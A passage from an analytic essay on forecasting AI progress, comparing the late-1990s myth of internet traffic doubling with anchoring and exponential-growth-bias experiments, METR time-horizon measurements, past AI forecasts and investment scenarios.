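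Contradictions in the public figures went unresolved. John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's internet business, said in one 1998 interview that its internet revenue was doubling each year and that the capacity of UUNET's links was growing tenfold a year. Both could be true only if prices fell about 80% a year, and Coffman and Odlyzko saw no sign that UUNET had cut its prices. Global Crossing told investors that traffic was doubling each year while WorldCom claimed tenfold growth. Financial analysts heard both claims and did not ask which was right.

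Veterans at the large networks told Odlyzko that they had stopped believing UUNET's claim by the late 1990s but did not want to criticise a colleague in public. The claim was also useful to them, because nobody examined expansion plans closely if the internet was exploding. AT&T's managers told customers that traffic was growing tenfold a year while two of the company's researchers were publishing estimates that it was doubling. Odlyzko persuaded the managers to stop in late 2000, and was surprised that many of them seemed disappointed. These accounts are recollections from ten years later, and people who had doubted the claim may have been more willing to reply. But the AT&T researchers' estimates were public from 1998.

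Traffic did surge in some places, which made the claim easier to believe. In 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to America and announced that users were filling it quickly. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third.

Supporters also treated doubt as a failure to understand exponential growth. In *Racing with an exponential*, a Stanford talk subtitled "the dangers of linear thinking in an exponential world", O'Dell (2000) said that UUNET's network had grown a million-fold in six years and assumed that it would need to grow by at least as much again in the next five. His last slide read "If you aren't scared, you don't understand", and Sidgmore used almost the same words in an interview with Chan, *Uunet's John Sidgmore preaches his technological gospel to Yvonne Chan*. O'Dell told the audience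 that his job was to have the capacity ready and that the sales staff were responsible for making sure there was demand for it.

A million-fold rise over six years means tenfold growth a year, but over five years it means about 16-fold growth a year, so O'Dell was planning for growth to speed up. His critics also expected exponential growth, with traffic doubling every year. Odlyzko argued that even this rate made a 25-year contract for a network link worth having for only about three years. The two sides disagreed about the growth rate, and only measurements of traffic could settle the question.

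### The defence: capacity, not traffic

In the NANOG discussion *pretty cool paper re "myth of Internet growth numbers"* (2000), held among network engineers, O'Dell answered the criticism by email. He accepted that traffic was doubling yearly, but said that UUNET's capacity, measured by multiplying the speed of each link by its length, had to double about every four months to keep up. Any computer might suddenly send data to any other, so the network needed large, long links to many places.

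Odlyzko accepts part of this defence in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble* (2010). He says that between 1997 and 2001 O'Dell and Sidgmore were mostly talking about the capacity of UUNET alone, and that the press and public thought the figure described all internet traffic. At a conference in 1998, the engineer Bob Lucky asked Sidgmore about traffic, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither noticed the difference.

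The defence does not cover what Kevin Boyne, UUNET's chief operating officer, told The Washington Post in September 2000. He said that "Internet usage has doubled every three months" for five years, which is a claim about usage rather than capacity. The capacity claim is also hard to believe over long periods, because it implies that after three years UUNET would have needed 512 times the capacity to carry eight times the traffic.

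In *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko worked backwards from UUNET's advertised network of 2001, about 250,000 miles of line that could carry 622 million bits a second. If its capacity had grown eightfold every year since 1994, it would have started with about one mile of such line. (Odlyzko's slides give an eighth of a mile because he counted one year too many.) That is equivalent to a single ordinary business line about 400 miles long, far too little for a national network. Even an accurate capacity figure would have shown UUNET's rivals only what it was building, and they needed to know how much capacity customers would use.

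### How far the case applies to AI

Forecasts of exponential growth in AI's capabilities rest on much better evidence than O'Dell's claim about internet traffic did. Outside groups test new models and publish the results, and several of the trends they track have held or sped up. METR found that AI time horizons were doubling about every four months, a finding the Bank of England cited in July. That rate is as dramatic as the one UUNET claimed, but it comes from tests by a group that sells no computing power.

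Outsiders can also see more of AI companies' revenue than telecoms analysts could see of internet traffic, because Anthropic and the hyperscalers publish accounts. Spending on chips and data centres is the closest equivalent to UUNET's figure, and investors who treat it as a measure of customer demand repeat the mistake reporters made in 1998.

A shortage of AI computing power in 2026 is strong evidence about demand in 2026 but much weaker evidence about 2029, because telecoms shortages turned into a glut within a few years. In 1998 a company might wait almost a year for a fast long-distance line, and in 2000 O'Dell said that his next upgrade needed four times the world's annual output of one type of laser. Some investors see a decisive difference in how fully customers use AI capacity. City AM's *Why the AI boom can't be compared to the dotcom bubble* reports the argument of Redpoint Ventures,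 a venture capital firm, that AI companies have real demand while telecoms companies used less than 3% of their fibre, but that fibre figure comes from after the crash.

The mistake forecasters are most likely to repeat is assuming that a growth rate shows how much paying demand there will be by a particular date. Capability tests do not measure how many firms will adopt AI, how soon, or what they will pay. Internet traffic was a poor guide to revenue even when the figures were right. At the end of 2000 the American internet carried at least 13 times as much data as mobile phones, by Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates, but earned about half as much. Fast technical progress can also create a surplus of capacity, as it did with fibre. If better models and chips cut the computing power needed for each task, customers must find many more tasks for AI or some data centres will stand idle.

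When Anthropic's revenue would be enough to support its computing commitments depends on how fast it grows. At October's pace, equivalent to almost fivefold growth in a year, it would be enough by about April 2027. If growth slowed as abruptly as internet traffic growth did in 1997, to one doubling a year, it would be enough in the autumn of 2027. At Cerf's 40% a year, it would not be enough until late 2028, and the payments for computing would fall due in the meantime.

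## Experiments on anchoring and on judging exponential growth

Telecoms planners in the late 1990s kept using an outdated growth rate. Anchoring may have been one reason, but we can't rerun the period with a different starting figure to find out. Psychologists can test for anchoring by giving randomly assigned groups different numbers and comparing their estimates. They have also tested how well people judge exponential growth, and the usual error is to underestimate it.

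### The wheel of fortune and the estate agents

For *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. They first spun a wheel of fortune, which gave a number between 0 and 100. People said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then made their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accurate answers did not reduce the effect of the wheel's number.

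Psychologists often express such results as an anchoring index, the gap between the two groups' estimates divided by the gap between their anchors. Here it is 20/55, or 36%. An index of zero would mean the wheel had no influence, and 100% would mean the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

People can also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another group the same numbers in ascending order. The median answer was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then raised the result far too little.

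Northcraft and Neale (1987) tested estate agents on a task from their own profession, in an experiment Plous describes in the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*. Dozens of agents spent 20 minutes looking round a house in Tucson, Arizona. They did not see its official appraisal of $135,000. Each agent had a ten-page packet about the house and its neighbours, and the packets differed only in the listing price.

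| Listing price in the packet | Agents' average estimate of the appraised value |
|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 |

The agents' estimates rose by $14,550 between the lowest and highest listing prices, which were $30,000 apart, giving an anchoring index of 49%. But the estimates rose by only about $2,000 across the top three prices, so a high listing price influenced the agents much less than a low one. A listing price is also a clue to what the seller thinks the house is worth, so some influence would be reasonable. The agents did not seem to notice the influence, though, since only about one in ten named the listing price among their three main considerations.

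Plous found the same effect on a subject that people cared about. In surveys of more than 2,000 people between 1985 and 1987, he asked some whether the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90% or 99%. Those asked about 1% then gave lower estimates than people who had seen no number, and those asked about 90% or 99% gave higher ones. Familiarity with nuclear issues made no significant difference.

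### What later studies found

Anchoring on a plausible number has held up when other researchers repeated the experiments, unlike many well-known psychology findings. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, asked 36 groups, 6,344 people in all, four anchoring questions and found a significant effect in every group. People told that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet guessed about 11,800 feet on average, while those told that it is lower than 45,500 feet guessed about 34,500. The true height is about 29,000 feet.

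*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average anchored person's estimate is closer to the anchor than about 80% of estimates in the comparison group. The effect stayed large after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Its size varied widely between studies, and the evidence suggested that random numbers have smaller anchoring effects, or none.

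The wheel of fortune, the most famous demonstration of anchoring, is therefore one of the less dependable ones. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares attempts to repeat a 2003 experiment in which students' social security numbers appeared to affect what they would pay for wine and other goods. A similar experiment using social security numbers found the effect, but two in which researchers rolled dice in front of the participants did not. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for goods and found a weaker effect than the early experiments had suggested.

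The LessWrong post makes anchoring look more sensible by suggesting that people take a number in a question as a hint, and rely on it most when they know little about the subject. Klein and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the effect was largest for the number of babies born each day in the United States and smallest for the distance between San Francisco and New York. A forecast from the head of an AI company is also a hint. A minister who has no other basis for an estimate should move towards it, but it is hard to know how far.

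### Two explanations

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor and move away from it, but stop too soon. For example, someone who finds any figure between 25% and 45% plausible would stop at 25% if they started from 10%, and at 45% if they started from 65%.

The same habit could make forecasters overconfident. In studies that asked people for a range with a 98% chance of containing the true value, about 30% of the true values fell outside the range, instead of the expected 2%. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this partly to people starting from their best estimate and adjusting too little in either direction.

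The rival explanation is selective recall. When people consider whether the figure could be 65%, they think of facts that would fit a high number, and those facts are still on their minds when they make their own estimate. On this account, an official who has just read that AI will soon do most office work will remember AI's successes more readily than its failed projects.

The remedy depends on the explanation. More time and effort should help if people stop adjusting too soon, but if they recall only one side of the evidence, they need to look deliberately for the other.

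The anchoring effect is much better established than either explanation of it, insufficient adjustment or selective recall. If people adjust away from an anchor and stop too soon, people in a hurry should stop even sooner and end up closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* and found no such effect of time pressure in four studies with 898 people. Yet *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, found more anchoring when people had to do another mental task at the same time, and concluded that its results fit adjustment better than selective recall. Psychologists have also failed to replicate a key experiment behind the recall theory.

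### Judging exponential growth

Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed psychology students at Penn State a pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked them to predict a later value. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before. The students' answers rose far more slowly. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describe the error with a simple formula. If a series really multiplies by eᵇ at each step, people continue it as if it multiplied by

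α e^(βb)

where β is the part of the true growth rate that they take into account, and α is a general willingness to name larger numbers. Perfect judgement would mean that α and β both equal 1. In the earlier experiments α was 1 or slightly more, but β was usually below 0.2.

Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 students at Leiden 20 seconds for each series and varied how many values each student saw. The table shows a typical response to this series, based on the lines the researchers fitted to the students' answers.

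| Values shown | Typical answer | Exponential answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 20, 148 | about 780 | about 8,100 |
| 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | about 440 | about 8,100 |
| 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148 | about 320 | about 8,100 |

With five values, α was 1.22 and β was 0.07, so students treated a series that grew by 172% at each step as if it grew by about 31%. Extra data made their answers worse. Wagenaar and Timmers suspected that people judge growth from the first few differences between neighbouring values, which get smaller as the values get closer together.

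The way growth is presented strongly affects people's estimates of it. *Intuition and exponential growth* asked people how many would have caught a disease after 30 days if cases grew by 9% a day. The correct answer was about 13,000. The median guess was 5,000 among people told the daily rate and 15,000 among people told the equivalent doubling time (about eight days). The share who guessed too low was 65% in the first group and 41% in the second.

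*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* tested 122 people on 20 graphs each during the Covid-19 pandemic. They badly underestimated growth on ordinary graphs but came close on logarithmic ones, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes and exponential growth looks like a straight line. People are good at extending straight lines, as Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found with 521 people in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*. The underestimation also shrinks when the same process is shown as a falling series, according to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*.

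Exponential growth bias is correlated with households' financial choices. In one survey, when a loan's payments implied an interest rate of 50% a year, the typical American consumer guessed a rate about 30 percentage points too low (Stango and Zinman, *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*). *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, after controlling for many other differences between them, though some remaining difference could still explain part of the correlation. The more biased households also gained more from financial advice.

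### Starting from the trend or from the present

Decision-makers may be anchored on exponential AI progress, or they may be unable to grasp it. The experiments support both ideas, depending on a person's initial expectations.

Suppose AI systems can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this task length doubles every four months, close to the rate METR has measured. A planner who extends that trend would predict 64-hour tasks after two years, correctly if the trend held. A manager who saw the length rise from one hour to two in the first four months, and expects the same one-hour gain every four months, would predict only seven hours. If growth instead slowed immediately to one doubling a year, the length after two years would be four hours, and the manager's prediction would be much closer.

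People who follow AI research usually see its progress as a doubling time or a line on a logarithmic chart, the formats in which people underestimate exponential growth least. For them, relying on an outdated trend may be a greater danger than underestimating growth. People who know AI mainly from using it at work are more like the Leiden students, with a few recent impressions and no stated growth rate.

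Investors often start from the recent past too, but this can make their forecasts too high. In 2014, Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer, two of the economists behind *Bubbles for Fama*, published a study of six sets of survey data on investors' expectations between 1963 and 2011. Investors expected the highest returns after share prices had risen, when standard valuation models predicted low ones. People who extend recent experience forecast too low early in an exponential rise and too high at the end of a boom. The same investor could therefore underestimate AI's abilities and overpay for AI shares.

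Failing to extend an exponential curve is also less of a mistake outside the laboratory. Wagenaar and Timmers told students to assume that growth would go on "uninhibited", but planners have no such guarantee. Epidemics run out of people to infect, and internet traffic stopped growing tenfold a year as soon as the first rush of new users had passed. Expecting a steep curve to flatten is generally reasonable, though it would have led to badly wrong forecasts about AI in recent years.

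People also misjudge the effect of a change in the growth rate. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* asked people how many infections a slower spread would prevent, and most gave a smaller number than the difference between their own forecasts for fast and slow spread. If investors make the same mistake, they will underestimate how much value a company loses when its growth slows, even if they can calculate each growth path correctly.

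### From students to boards and ministries

These experiments used house prices, trivia, diseases and abstract numbers, so applying their results to AI planning is an inference. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) make that inference for security policy in *The Rise of the Futurists*. They argue that planners who work from a single AI scenario are more likely to anchor on it, and that adding detail makes a scenario seem more probable. They rely on older research and ran no experiment.

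Professionals do anchor, as the estate agents did. A later test, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, put agents' anchoring index at 67%. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues found an effect of 0.58 standard deviations in studies of legal decisions that included a group without an anchor, though they suspected publication bias. In the *Metastudy*, people who felt they knew more about a subject anchored less. But hardly anyone knows much about AI in 2030, so expertise may protect a board less when it plans for AI than when it estimates next year's electricity bill.

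It is less clear whether high stakes protect people from anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found signs of less anchoring when people were paid to be accurate, but the *Metastudy* found that incentives made little or no difference. Real markets seem to correct much of the error. In a study of more than 14,000 home sales, asking 10 to 20% too much raised the final price of an average home by only $117 to $163. Buyers could compare houses and walk away, whereas a ministry that commits to a ten-year AI plan has fewer chances to learn that its first number was wrong.

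Boards also have months rather than 20 seconds, and staff with spreadsheets. A spreadsheet prevents arithmetic mistakes, but *Misperception of Exponential Growth* distinguishes these from conceptual errors, which a calculator cannot fix. It also found that people greatly overestimate the accuracy of their answers. Someone still has to choose the growth rate, and the telecoms companies calculated correctly from a wrong one, so exponential growth bias does not explain their losses.

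Researchers could test officials directly for anchoring by giving two randomly chosen groups the same evidence about AI, plus a forecast of rapid progress for one group and slow progress for the other. Different estimates would show that the forecasts had influence, which good forecasts should have. Researchers could then give each group the other's forecast and give both the same strong new evidence, such as two years of measurements showing that progress had slowed. If the groups' estimates still differed once they had the same information, the first forecast would be acting as an anchor.

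## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

The laboratory studies suggest that people will underestimate rapid progress in AI, while the fibre glut shows that a whole industry can overestimate growth. AI forecasters have made both mistakes, mostly underestimating progress on tests with clear right answers, such as mathematics and programming, and overestimating how quickly AI would take over whole jobs.

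### How METR measures a time horizon

Many forecasts now rely on the time horizon, a measure that METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do well-defined tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

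p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, h was 2 hours 17 minutes, and it had an 80% chance of success on 25-minute tasks. Those figures imply a k of about 0.8, so on this curve GPT-5 has a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task.

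METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR times have no background in the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new contractor than for an experienced employee.

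*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the best model in March 2025 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend to November 2026 would have predicted about six hours. By then, public models reached up to 27 hours and the doubling time was about 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Even this exponential forecast would have been too low by a factor of more than four, although the newer figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks.

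The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of early 2026, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an error range of 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times. A plausible systematic error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

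Doublings of the time horizon also vary in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This may have made progress look faster than it was while models were moving through that range. It can't explain the recent acceleration, since the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025.

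### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for paid forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. They expected about 13% by June 2022 and did not expect 50% until 2025. A Google model scored 50% in June 2022.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and 80 experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity. Three years later, the institute checked what probabilities they had given to the results AI achieved.

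| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The typical superforecaster expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the typical expert in 2030. Two AI companies achieved it in July 2025. The same advances in AI produced all four results, so the four forecasting errors are not independent. The forecasters were not pessimistic about all technology, since they expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did.

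In surveys, AI researchers have underestimated progress on the same kind of task. AI Impacts, a research group, asked hundreds of them in 2016 when AI would have an even chance of matching people at various tasks. Their typical answer for the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, was about 2050. In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90. But the researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well as shop staff by about 2022, which was too early.

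In the group's 2022 survey, researchers gave AI an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved to 2047. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation, the typical answer was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap shows how strongly the wording affected the answers. Any single date from such a survey deserves little weight, but the shift towards earlier dates is informative because the wording stayed the same between the two surveys.

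Specialists who follow the trend have also been surprised. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest measured time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecast was much too cautious. By November, however, the longest measured horizon was 27 hours, close to her original forecast. The comparison is inexact because the tasks changed, but she may have reacted too strongly to one good result.

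Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research were too low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), and METR's team had not expected a large one. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Anthropic may also have been slow to recognise the speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

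### Forecasts that were too fast

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record of about 1,200 training places in radiology. By then, regulators had approved hundreds of AI tools for the field, but most detect one condition in one kind of scan, and radiologists also plan examinations, advise other doctors and talk to patients. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

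Forecasts for self-driving taxis missed by a similar margin. Ford said in 2016 that it would mass-produce cars without steering wheels by 2021, then closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla started a small service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but it was still expanding city by city more than five years later.

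Part of that delay was technical, because a self-driving car has to handle rare events, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. A system that can handle 99% of journeys is still unsafe without a driver. Regulators and the cost of maps, depots and vehicles then slowed expansion.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI that matches the best human programmers in March 2027, takes over AI research that summer and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors called 2027 a plausible year rather than their average forecast, and his own median was 2028.

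AI progress was at first slower than the scenario predicted. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, by mid-2025. In tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a forum discussion, one participant pointed out that the best score that August was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario appeared. That was about half the predicted gain. The AI Futures Project, the authors' organisation, later graded its 2025 forecasts and put progress on measurable items at about 65% of the predicted pace. By then Kokotajlo was giving a date of around 2030.

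In 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-authors again moved their forecast dates earlier. Benchmark scores had sped up in a way that Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). After METR's report on Anthropic, co-author Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027. He calculated that, if METR was right, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

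These forecasters moved away from 2027 when progress looked slow and returned to it when progress looked fast, so they plainly were not anchored on that year. Their latest forecast depends heavily on METR's report, which they named as their biggest source. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but worried that others were overreacting, and he put the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

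### Does the pattern hold?

The table sorts these forecasts into those about capability and those about deployment in everyday work.

| Forecast | Type | Error |
|---|---|---|
| About 13% on MATH by June 2022 | Capability | Too slow by about three years |
| Olympiad gold in 2030 or 2035 | Capability | Too slow by five or ten years |
| Putnam contest in about 2050 | Capability | Too slow by about 25 years |
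| Folding laundry by about 2022 | Capability | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* on SWE-bench in mid-2025 | Capability | Too fast by some months |
| No need for new radiologists within five to ten years | Both | Too fast |
| A million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Both | Too fast by at least six years |

Forecasters have generally underestimated AI capability and overestimated deployment, but there are exceptions to both patterns. Robots took longer than forecast to do laundry and drive because those tasks were technically hard, not because customers were slow to adopt the robots. Deployment has also beaten expectations in some cases. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

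The forecasting errors divide better by whether a computer can check the result. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematics problems because software can mark the answers, and progress on these tasks was faster than forecasters expected. Driving, laundry and a radiologist's whole job are harder to train a model on and to check, and forecasts for them came true late or have not yet come true.

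Who made a forecast also matters. Tournament participants answered questions that someone else had chosen, while several of the famous deployment forecasts came from executives with products to sell. People also remember forecasts like Hinton's because they failed, so a list of famous forecasts will overrepresent failures.

### What the trend depends on

AI models improve when developers train them with more computing power or with better algorithms that get more from the same computing power. Investors have paid for much of the added computing power. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of continuing METR's curve. Investors are therefore using the curve to justify spending that its continuation depends on.

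AI's help with research is a newer cause of faster progress. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and attributes about 80% of the extra speed to AI. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

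The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident the acceleration did not come from training compute growing faster. Staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. People can misjudge their own speed, and a researcher who writes code faster may still wait days for an experiment to finish.

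Other explanations for the acceleration are still possible. METR's estimate uses Anthropic's index of test scores, which covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. That is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because inputs also include staff and the computing power used for experiments.

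Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR needs the company's permission for access. Anyone who uses the figure is therefore trusting METR's judgement.

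### If investment falls

A rough calculation shows how much a forecast might change if the money ran short. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. Together, these trends increase effective computing power about 12-fold a year, or 3.6 doublings. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months doubles 3.3 times a year, so each doubling of effective computing power has gone with slightly less than one doubling of the horizon. The table assumes that this relationship holds and starts from a horizon of 27 hours.

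| What happens to computing power and algorithms | Horizon doubles every | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows fourfold a year, algorithms threefold | 3.6 months | 2,700 hours |
| Computing power only doubles each year | 5 months | 760 hours |
| Computing power stops growing | 8 months | 210 hours |
| Computing power stops growing and algorithms improve at half speed | 16 months | 75 hours |
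| Computing power stops growing, but AI's help doubles the speed of algorithmic progress | 4 months | 1,600 hours |

The 2,700 hours in the top row are about 16 months of full-time work. The figures are only as reliable as Epoch's estimates, which predate much of the recent change in how companies train models. Two people who agree about today's models could still make forecasts for 2028 that differ by a factor of more than 30, depending on what they expect from investment and research.

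In the fourth row, algorithmic progress also slows, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Using AI to help with research also costs money. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over a working year. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, but a company short of computing power would have to choose between using it for training, experiments or AI research assistants.

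A fall in spending would slow the growth of computing power well before stopping it. Suppose a company owns 100 chips and bought 60 of them this year, so its total grew by 150%. If it buys only 30 next year, its total still grows by 30%. Data centres under construction and existing purchase commitments will also keep adding capacity for some time after share prices fall.

If revenue had kept growing eightfold a year, the rate Todd calculated for early 2026, AI companies could soon have paid for far more computing power themselves and relied less on investors. But revenue growth has since slowed at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the fall in AI shares makes the top row of the table less likely than it was in June. Neither METR's measurements nor the test scores show a slowdown in AI progress yet.

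### Technical reasons for a slowdown

Some researchers expected progress to slow because developers would run out of text to train on. Epoch estimated in 2024 that developers could use up the supply of public text between 2026 and 2032. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, which requires less human writing. METR saw no sign at Anthropic that data, algorithms or computing power would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this because it had changed its mind several times. Anthropic removed the supporting analysis.

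Power is a more immediate limit, because a data centre without a grid connection adds no computing capacity. Late deliveries and local opposition have already delayed some capacity. The effect on AI progress would resemble the second row of the table and appear a year or more after the delays.

Reinforcement learning may become too expensive to expand as quickly as before. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, found that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large part of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. Cost may still become a limit, because researchers' use of AI at OpenAI rose by 62% in one month, a pace that would increase it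 more than 300-fold in a year.

The best evidence for a limit comes from work that is hard to score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

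Naam argues from company data that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while test scores imply several hours. He finds that the length of task AI could complete at that success rate at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts predicted.

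OpenAI's results for longer tasks show faster progress. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. October's rate was 11 points lower for the longer tasks. If it were another 11 points lower for tasks of eight to 16 hours, it would be 24%, about the same as March's rate for tasks of two to four hours. That implies that the length of task agents can do at a given success rate doubled every three and a half months, close to METR's rate, although researchers may also have learned which tasks to give the agents.

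Both findings can be true if agents improved at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. A 46% success rate is very useful to a researcher who can spot and discard failed attempts, but much less useful to a hospital or bank that needs nearly every result to be right.

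## How fast firms use AI, and what they did in advance

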